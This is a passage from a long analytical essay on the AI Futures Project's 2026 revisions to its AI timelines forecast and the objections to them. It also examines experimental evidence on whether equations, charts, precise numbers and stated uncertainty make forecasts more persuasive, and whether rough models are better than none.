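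*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about the same figure, 1.72. The same calculation gives 1.32 when applied to the estimate for all developers. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3, which would give 1.24 or 2.6. The single number used in the forecast therefore had a wide range, and one of its two inputs was a guess.

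Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in what each researcher gets done, because progress depends on computing power as well as labour. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November 2026.

### Keeping only the runs that fit

The team kept only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate and left the model's equations and parameter distributions unchanged.

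The invented battery forecast, with three doublings to go, shows what such filtering does. In the central case, a doubling takes two design generations of five years each. With the factor-of-two ranges, just under 4% of runs have doublings of 3.5 years or less. If engineers now report that energy per kilogram is doubling every 3.5 years, keeping only the runs with that rate cuts the median from 30 years to 10.5. In a typical surviving run, a doubling needs 1.2 generations and each generation takes three years. Nobody has measured either number, and the filter selects them only because nothing else in the model can produce fast doublings.

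Suppose that batteries improved because manufacturers removed a heavy casing, which they can do only once. Progress would soon return to a doubling every ten years, and 10.5 years would be far too early. No run includes a casing, so no selection of runs can represent this possibility. Suppose also that the forecaster started with a 10% suspicion that the model lacked something important, and that such a gap would lead to doublings this fast one time in five. The measurement favours the model's fastest runs over its slower ones, but it should also raise the suspicion about the model as a whole to about 36%.

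Filtering the AI Futures Model's runs gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. That was three months after the team published the forecast. In the typical run that passed the filter, AI had already matched a median human researcher by September 2026 in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth doing. METR had not measured this, and the figure came from the model's assumptions about what could produce a 1.7-fold acceleration. When the team also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

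Lifland and colleagues accepted that the model had been wrong. They looked for explanations in its parameters and structure but could not reach strong conclusions. As with the recalibrated World3, adjusting a model to new numbers does not test its equations. The February date comes from runs selected using METR's estimate, so citing both the date and the estimate as reasons to expect automation soon counts much of the same evidence twice.

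### The simpler extrapolations and the title

The team gave several other extrapolations, most of which do not model any further speedup from automation.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
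| Automation levels of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| Staff reports of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

These methods are no more independent than the three used in August. The research-taste calculation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and two of the others use staff reports of their own productivity. But the methods do not need the filtered runs, and they make 2027 a reasonable central estimate for anyone who accepts METR's figures. The filtered model gives the earliest date in the table, but the forecasters did not adopt that date. They wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027.

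The full title of their post was "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title roughly matches the forecast if the explosion begins with a Superhuman AI Researcher. But if it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the team's term for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, they gave only a 35% to 65% chance of that before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, yet the team urges companies in the same post to slow down. The title omits both the probability and the condition, which was also the problem with the name *AI 2027*.

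The forecasters named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their change of mind, and they believed it over the unfiltered model when the two disagreed. By the counterfactual test, then, the model did not change their minds. Trusting the report is to their credit as forecasters, but it means the case for 2027 depends on METR's estimate and on what one expects to follow from it.

### Objections to the new date

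Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed position. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field as one more research milestone. People who expect superintelligence much later usually dispute that step, for instance because AI developers would need data from fields where data are hard to collect. METR's report has no evidence on this, so it should not change the minds of people whose doubts are about that step.

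Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier explained METR's result with a sevenfold speedup of labour, which makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast in a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. But if the sevenfold speedup were real, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI systems. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speedup of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12.

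The polls are weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an N-fold speedup strictly, as help equivalent to having every employee work N times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Its author had already considered even a fourfold speedup very unlikely. In July METR (2026) estimated that an eightfold rise in code output would make researchers 2.3 to 2.9 times as productive, and warned that AI-written code may be wordier and less useful. However, OpenAI's question probably understates AI's total benefit, because it compared new AI with slightly older AI rather than with no AI.

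Tadepalli's alternative explanation is faster growth in computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of the latter. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend speeds up progress 1.24-fold. If the two effects multiply, combining this with the 1.12 from labour gives just under 1.4, which matches METR's figure for all developers but falls well short of the doubling at Anthropic. Tadepalli does expect the true contribution from labour to be somewhat larger than 1.12.

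Davidson (2026) had addressed part of this question four days earlier in *Updates from METR report*. He considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He argues that once progress has sped up, at least one link in the feedback loop must be stronger than people thought, unless other inputs such as hiring or experimental computing also grew faster. Tadepalli's argument depends on that exception, and published data on Anthropic's experimental computing would do much to settle whether it applies. Davidson describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

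Ramez Naam's objection concerns time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long. By Naam's reconstruction, the best AI of 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 in Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

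Naam lists three replies from critics: that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the extrapolation, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks of a given length are impossible, no AI can reach 80% on them. The horizon should also be much shorter when it is measured against people who know the work well than against outside contractors. Neither impossible tasks nor the choice of human timings explains slow growth between June and October.

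The comparison most weakens forecasts that treat a time horizon as the length of job an AI could take over in a real company. The November forecast relies much less on time horizons, but METR's doubling also comes from well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how well the result applies to broader work. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks the revisions go in the right direction, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

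### Updating a forecast or rescuing it

People can also recalculate a date to protect a belief. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, read the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as years, counted them from 457 BC, and expected Christ to return between March 1843 and March 1844. When that period ended, his followers corrected for the missing year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, which moved the result from 1843 to 1844. The preacher Samuel Snow used the Jewish Day of Atonement to set the date at 22 October. After that day passed too, many left the movement. One group, from which the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew, decided that the date had been right and the event had taken place in heaven.

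The Millerites gave up each date only after it had passed, and nothing they had observed in the meantime gave them a basis for choosing the next one. Forecasters who are updating abandon a date while it could still come true, because of evidence or an argument that outsiders can examine. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, when it published a model whose forecast was years later than its best-known date, which was still more than a year away. The 2026 revisions are weaker evidence that the team is willing to give up a claim, since they moved the forecast back towards 2027. They do fit the wider record, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected slower progress.

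Some of the team's changes make its record harder to score. The team first emphasised the superhuman coder milestone, then the Automated Coder, and then the Superhuman AI Researcher. The forecasters had also not agreed on whether their dates should allow for deliberate slowdowns. Since August the team has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if companies slow down in 2027, a missed date will not count against the forecast.

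The filtered model can be tested sooner. Half of its runs produce a Superhuman AI Researcher by about February 2027. If none has arrived by the spring, and nobody has slowed down, the team could discard the runs that produced one by then and keep the rest, which would still fit the observations. Repeating that every few months would protect the model from its failed predictions. METR may also publish a new estimate for Anthropic, and if it is close to 1.3, the forecasters should push their dates back as readily as they brought them forward in November.

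## Whether numbers and equations make a claim more persuasive

The AI Futures Project explained each of its revisions in detail, but probably few of the people who remember the year 2027 have read those explanations. For those who haven't, a model adds authority only if seeing it briefly, or knowing that it exists, makes the forecast easier to believe. Critics of quantification tend to assume that it does, and Porter's engineers, who calculated because nobody trusted their judgement, seem to have expected the same. Psychologists who tested this assumption found mostly small effects, some of them in the opposite direction.

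### An equation with no meaning

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who moved into social science, suspected that social scientists were too impressed by mathematics. To test this, he recruited 200 American adults for *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

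Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The added sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract was about sequential effects.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
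| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 points |

The overall advantage is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much people's two ratings differed anyway. Experience of reading research didn't protect people, since the effect was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Training in mathematics may have protected people in the first group of fields, but Eriksson pointed out that some other difference between the fields could explain the result. The figure for medicine is based on only 16 people, so the true effect there could be anything from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 11.5.

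The experiment also can't show whether readers were impressed by the mathematical symbols or gave the researchers credit for extra work. According to the added sentence, the researchers had developed a model, which would have been a further achievement if true, and Eriksson did not test the same sentence without the equation. This matters less for forecasts than for abstracts, because most people who hear about a forecasting model never see its equations.

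### Charts and a failed replication

In a better-known study from 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University asked 61 people to read about a new drug and showed some of them a simple graph that repeated the text. Of those who saw the graph, 97% believed that the drug worked, compared with 68% of the others. In a second study, described in Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*, the people without a graph read the numbers twice instead. Both groups remembered the information equally well, so the graph apparently did not persuade people by helping them remember. It had more effect on people who agreed with the statement "I believe in science". In a third study, with 57 people, those who saw the drug's chemical formula expected it to work for two hours longer than the others did, according to GBH's *just seeing charts and graphs makes drug claims more credible*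 (2014).

Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, considered whether the chart might have given people a good reason to be convinced, by helping them understand how well the drug worked. They repeated the chart experiment four times, with 623 people in all. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so, though the chart seemed to improve understanding very slightly. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a replication database, lists this as the only attempt to replicate the original study and records it as a failure.

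Dragicevic and Jansen allow that the effect may appear under particular conditions, but their sample was ten times the size of the one behind the 97% figure. There is now little reason to think that a chart persuades people just by looking scientific. Charts can still mislead through their content. The drug chart only repeated the text, but the curve in *AI 2027* gave readers new information, because it appeared to show that METR's measurements led to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Readers who found it convincing were responding to what the curve showed, and the fault lay in how it was drawn.

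### Precise numbers and round ones

A precise figure might persuade people because it sounds confident. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer showed volunteers answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. The volunteers thought somebody who answered "20.85 miles" was more confident than somebody who answered "21 miles", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In the second experiment, 163 people guessed product prices with the help of suggestions from an audience, then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had suggested figures like $63 to those who had suggested $60, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*.

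A much larger experiment points the other way. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, had 3,422 American adults use a mock website that estimated their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The site gave everyone a figure close to 2%, with up to three decimal places. People who saw "2%" were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to rate the estimate highly believable than people who saw decimals, although precision explained only about 0.3% of the variation in the ratings.

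Witteman and colleagues also varied how elaborate the calculator seemed by asking some people 11 questions before showing them their result and asking others 17. The number of questions made no significant difference to whether people believed the result. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a more complicated model is more convincing.

The results may differ because readers know that a distance can be measured to a hundredth of a mile, but doubt that anyone can know a person's risk of cancer to three decimal places. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on verbal and numerical estimates, makes a similar point. Numbers suggest that the speaker has measured or calculated something, but a speaker who gives an exact prediction of something incalculable loses credibility. The review adds that sounding confident backfires once people can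 see how accurate the speaker was. Someone forecasting the 2050s runs little risk of this, because readers can't check the forecast for decades.

Round numbers are also easier to remember. The people who saw decimals had 30% to 39% lower odds of recalling their risk even approximately. Given this evidence, Cotra's rounding of 2052 to 2050 probably made the date easier to believe and repeat.

### What a stated range costs

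Forecasters may leave out their uncertainty because they fear that readers would trust them less if they stated it. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments, one of them on the live BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. In a typical version, some participants read that British unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Others read the same figure followed by "range between 17,000 and 215,000", or by a sentence saying that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The next table gives the combined effects from the first four experiments in standard deviations.

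| Compared with giving the number alone | Adding a numerical range | Adding a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The middle row means that about 44% of people who saw a range would trust the number more than the average person who saw none, compared with about 29% of people who read the sentence. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The pattern held for migration figures, a subject on which the British public is divided, and people's views on migration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

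In the third experiment, giving a range without the central figure reduced trust in the number, but giving both did not. That result supports the format of the table in Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement, which gives each median beside its range. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make people see the number as less certain, so a forecaster who writes only "an estimated 2030" does not convey the uncertainty to most readers.

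In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and people found the number about equally uncertain each time. The participants may not have known what counts as a wide range for unemployment. Readers can more easily judge a range of years, but they may still notice that a forecast has a range and forget how wide it is.

These were official statistics about the recent past, so forecasts might fare worse. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) partly tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*. In an international experiment with 10,519 people, a numerical range around COVID-19 figures slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source. In a further study, they found a similarly small effect for estimates of future figures. These experiments did not test a range as wide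 as "2026 to after 2050". A range that wide could lead a reader to conclude, correctly, that the forecaster doesn't know.

### How AI forecasts affect readers

A survey experiment suggests that the headline date in a forecast is not the main thing that persuades people. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally produced no more concern about losing jobs than later ones, and no more support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern a little but did not change which policies people supported.

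When each forecast was considered separately, only the one for 2060 raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) that this forecast may have seemed more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. That is possible, but the other dates could have had almost the same effect and narrowly missed significance. The survey also took place before most people had seen AI do long pieces of work unaided, so an early date may be easier to believe now.

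Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms such as bias, which worried them much more throughout. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise found that talk of jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than talk of extinction. They want to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in which messages work. One obstacle they list is that people underestimate exponential growth, which would make a forecast built on repeated doublings hard to grasp intuitively.

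Longer arguments move people by modest amounts. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The average probability they put on AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

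| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | None | −4 points |

The survey had no control group, the speaker helped to write it up, and people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to agree. The drop among experts comes from two people. Newcomers clearly changed their estimates the most, but they and the well-informed had arrived with similar ones. If such arguments had a large and lasting effect, one would expect people who already knew them to start higher, unless the newcomers who chose to attend were unusually worried.

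Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes a controlled experiment from around 2016. Scott Alexander used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign each of them one of four essays on AI risk or, as a control, an unrelated essay about whether we live in a simulation. More than 3,600 people took part. Concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the gain remained a month later. The four essays varied in length and style, but their effects did not differ significantly. Readers' confidence that humans will invent human-level AI before 2100 rose only from 5.7 to 5.9. Participants followed Alexander's blog, and most already knew the subject fairly well.

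### From an experiment to a public argument

None of these AI studies gave one group a forecast with a model and another group the same forecast without it. The evidence on equations comes from Eriksson's study, which paid participants 50 cents for about five minutes' work. They had no stake in the answer, no time to look anything up, and no critic to tell them the equation was nonsense. By contrast, people argued about *AI 2027* for more than a year.

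A long public debate could weaken the effect of a bad model. A critic such as titotal can publicly show the flaws in a model, which would be much harder to do with a bare opinion, and people with technical training seem to be the least impressed by mathematics for its own sake. The debate could also strengthen the effect, because most people hear about a forecast from somebody else. A journalist or official who can't assess the simulation may repeat the date and add that researchers have modelled it, and the people who hear this then trust the journalist or official. Experiments in which each person reads one text alone can't detect this.

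Lifland and Kokotajlo are the clearest examples of people persuaded by the AI 2027 model, since both changed their forecasts partly because of it. They understood the calculations and were not swayed by the mere presence of equations, but the model still contained the errors critics later found. Readers who resist meaningless mathematics can still be misled by a sensible calculation that uses a wrong number.

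Researchers could measure the effect on everyone else by randomly assigning people to read *AI 2027* with or without its timelines supplement and asking them when they expect a superhuman coder. They could ask again a month later, after half of each group had read the critique.

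## Whether a rough model is better than none, and how to audit one

A model with serious faults may still be worth publishing if people would make worse decisions without it. Lifland and Kokotajlo take this view in the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal. They write that the alternative to modelling the arrival of powerful AI is "vibes", and that vibes plus modelling is better than vibes alone.

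### What the defence assumes

The defence of rough models starts from the claim that nobody can avoid acting on a forecast. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AI when making that decision is in effect assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids every long commitment because the future is uncertain is assuming that it may be close.

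This is correct, but it doesn't show that the person needs a detailed model. Suppose, with invented figures, that law school costs $240,000 in fees and lost wages, then raises pay by $20,000 a year for 30 years, or $600,000 in total. Ignoring interest, it is worth the money if the chance that AI wipes out the extra pay before it begins is below (600,000 − 240,000) / 600,000, or 60%. Someone who can only place that chance between 5% and 40% can enrol without narrowing the range.

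Lifland and Kokotajlo also argue that publishing a model lets other people criticise and improve it. Their own model supports this, since two outsiders found mistakes in it that had a large effect on its forecast. A simulation also gives intermediate predictions, such as next year's time horizons, that people can check before the main event. But these benefits depend on critics having weeks to spend on the model.

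The last premise is that unaided intuition is worse than a rough calculation. Scott Alexander defends it in Slate Star Codex's *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), using a puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%. A doctor who has forgotten how common the disease is, and guesses 3% instead of 1%, will calculate a chance of about 20%, which is much closer to the correct answer than 80% is.

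The made-up number works here because the doctor has the right equation. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is certain, so only the guess can be wrong. Long-range forecasters usually have to guess the equation too, so the example gives no reason to expect that a made-up number will work for them.

Alexander recommends using such calculations as a second opinion, since they fail in different ways from intuition. He does not say that people should always obey them, and he warns that arithmetic can lead people to absurd decisions that common sense would reject. In the comments under the Slate Star Codex essay, one reader objected that "0.05", unlike "a fairly small chance", sounds as if it came from a technical manual. Alexander agreed that people should label invented numbers as invented.

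Another commenter argued that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to find out which values would change the decision, as in the law school calculation. A third replied that such a duty would discourage people from using numbers at all. That worry is reasonable for private decisions, but it is a weak reason for a team publishing a forecast to a large audience to skip the check.

### When splitting a guess helps

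Most rough models divide a hard question into parts and multiply the answers. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested whether this makes people more accurate. They randomly assigned 280 people, recruited through a student newspaper, either to estimate quantities directly or to estimate several components, which were then combined. The table gives the typical error as a ratio, so 1 is perfect and 10 means the answer was ten times too high or too low.

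| Quantity | Direct guess | Guess in parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |

In the experiment, splitting the estimates into parts improved the answers for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as about twentyfold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

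Splitting an estimate into parts helps with very large numbers because people have little feel for them. An earlier paper that Armstrong co-wrote misprinted the number of cards sent to a radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other researchers repeated the figure without questioning it.

Breaking an estimate into parts fails when the parts are as hard to estimate as the whole, or when the errors all go the same way. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Both problems affected the question about Argentine immigrants. Participants disagreed about each component as much as other people did about the total, and their errors were not independent.

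Long-range forecasts often have the same problems. How often life begins on a habitable planet is no easier to estimate than the number of civilisations in the Galaxy, and one optimistic forecaster may choose every input. The experiment also used questions whose answers could be found in an almanac. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post, argues that such studies provide little evidence about forecasts of whether an event will happen. It cites a 1993 warning by Goodwin and Wright that splitting a question can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra judgements tire people.

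### Pindyck's charge against climate economics

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks that some models are worse than none. He criticizes integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified climate with a simplified economy. The US government used three of them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) calls them close to useless for this purpose and says that they give the modeller's opinions a "veneer of scientific legitimacy".

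Pindyck's main example is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts for each year of delay. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as 76 cents today at a rate of 5% a year, and as $37 at 1%. William Nordhaus used a fairly high rate and got a social cost of $11 a ton, while the economist Nicholas Stern used a low one and recommended policies that implied more than $200. Their models also differed, but that mattered little by comparison. Pindyck writes that "the model itself is almost a distraction" once people agree on a discount rate.

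He also objects that modellers invented the equation linking temperature to economic damage, with no theory or data to support it. He compares the result to *The Limits to Growth*, which he thinks people trusted because its argument came with a computer simulation. But he credits early climate-economy models with teaching economists how emissions, temperature and income might be connected, and says the trouble began when governments took exact figures from them.

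Instead of using these models, Pindyck would ask experts how likely various catastrophes are. In his example, a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50% add up to an expected loss of 7.5%. He would then divide the present value of avoiding such losses by the emissions cuts needed to avoid them, which gives a cost per ton. Pindyck admits that this is also a model. It still depends on the discount rate, since a loss 50 years away counts seven times as much at 1% as at 5%. The advantage of his method is that readers can see every guess.

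Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, reply that the government has to use some number. US agencies must compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and leaving out climate damage sets its value at zero. In 2006 the highway safety agency left it out of its fuel economy rules for light trucks because it considered the estimates too uncertain. A federal appeals court ruled this arbitrary because the value of cutting emissions "is certainly not zero". In 2008 the agency proposed $7 a ton, and five months later it used $2 for damage to the United States and $33 for damage to the world.

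To avoid such swings, Metcalf and Stock want a single official estimate that outside experts review and the government revises on a fixed schedule. They think a panel of experts would be harder to check and easier to influence politically. They also object to barring the panel from using integrated assessment models, but this misreads Pindyck, who says experts can base their opinions on these models.

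The court case is a strong example of Lifland's first premise, because refusing to estimate a cost had the same effect as estimating it at zero. But the case does not show that the estimate needs an elaborate model. If the discount rate largely determines the answer, officials learn more from a short calculation that displays the rate prominently than from a long one that hides it.

### Plans that do not depend on a date

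titotal's objection to rough models is about what people do with them. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone acts on it, and objects to people making life decisions based on the AI 2027 model. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, on the grounds that another shaky date would only make people overconfident. The critique recommends plans that work however AI develops, and warns against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

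Lifland broadly agrees with this advice but says that nobody can apply it without some rough probabilities. Two people can both be extremely uncertain about when AGI will arrive and still need different plans. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years should see about a 1% chance of it in the next ten, while someone who gives some weight to the short forecasts of AI executives should see a much higher chance.

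Some choices also have no safe middle option. Someone who wants to work on AI policy might join a government immediately if AGI is three years away, but spend a decade building expertise if it is thirty years away. Doing half of each could fail in both cases, and waiting is also risky.

One can often decide whether a rough model is good enough by asking how high the probability must be for a plan to make sense. Corrections to the AI 2027 model lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Someone whose plan made sense only above 50% was relying on the errors, but someone whose plan already made sense at 10% could have ignored the dispute, unless they thought the corrected estimate was also far too high.

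### From a bad model to a safe world

People who reject a model often also reject the danger it describes. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* reports that opponents of climate policy misinterpreted Pindyck's work in this way, seizing on the opening of an abstract that said the models tell us "very little". But Pindyck thought the possibility of a catastrophe was the main reason for a strict climate policy, and that the models could not account for it.

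Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that we should take the plunge.

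To find a stronger version of the argument, Alexander imagines that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Disasters on this scale have been very rare, but nothing like the starship has happened before, so it is unclear which history is relevant. For AI, one could count major inventions, none of which has killed everyone, or new and more intelligent human species, which Alexander says have always replaced their predecessors. One could also list a hundred things the aliens might do and give each a 1% chance, but anyone could then lower the estimated danger by adding more harmless possibilities. A lack of proof that the aliens are hostile also doesn't make the chance that they are hostile zero.

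Alexander's own rule, that a completely uncertain statement deserves a probability of 50%, has the same problem as the list of a hundred stories, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. "They kill us or they don't" gives one half, while "they kill us, help us or ignore us" gives one third. A kinder reading of Cowen is that long arguments about an unpredictable future should not change anyone's mind very much. That would be a reason to keep one's previous estimate of the danger, but not to lower it.

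Greater uncertainty can make an early event more likely. In the battery example from the first section, the median wait is 30 years however uncertain the guesses are. If each guess is right to within 10%, electric airliners have practically no chance of arriving within ten years. If each is right only to within a factor of two, the chance is about 7%, and if one of them is right only to within a factor of four, it is about 14%. The chance of waiting more than 90 years rises by the same amount. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about critics of the biological anchors report, who noticed that the forecast might be wrong but considered only that AI might come later.

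The opposite mistake is to treat a model as proven because it has survived criticism. Suppose a reader gives a model a 20% chance of being right, and it then passes a test that half of all wrong models would also pass. Its chance of being right rises to only 33%. The AI Futures Project still considers its original timelines model one of the best available, and it may be, but it could still be badly wrong because the few alternatives are also rough.

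### Auditing the assumptions

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed sensitivity auditing for models that governments use in disputed decisions. An audit goes further than sensitivity analysis by examining who built the model, why, and what it leaves out. Their 2012 paper *What do I make of your Latinorum?* takes its title from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a young man who wants to get married.

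The method has seven rules. Auditors first check whether the mathematics clarifies the argument or mainly intimidates people. They then look for unstated assumptions and check whether anyone has made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is. For example, a ministry may understate uncertainty to justify a new rule, or a company may exaggerate it to delay one. Modellers should find their most sensitive assumptions before critics do, open their work to inspection, and analyse its uncertainty thoroughly. They should also "do the right sums", because a correct calculation is no use if it answers the wrong question.

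In 2020 Saltelli and 21 co-authors, including Porter and Ravetz, published their manifesto in *Nature*, while governments were using models of COVID-19 to decide on lockdowns. They ask modellers to pay attention to assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. Their warning about hubris concerns complexity. Adding detail can remove errors caused by omissions, but each new parameter brings its own uncertainty, so beyond some point a more realistic model gives less reliable answers. On unknowns, they ask modellers to admit when nobody has an answer, even if a politician wants a number.

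An audit still depends on the auditor's judgement. Two auditors could disagree about which question a model should be used to answer, and a hostile one could find fault with anything. But an audit is more useful than a general complaint about guesswork because it identifies a particular assumption that the modellers can defend or change.

### Grading where a number came from

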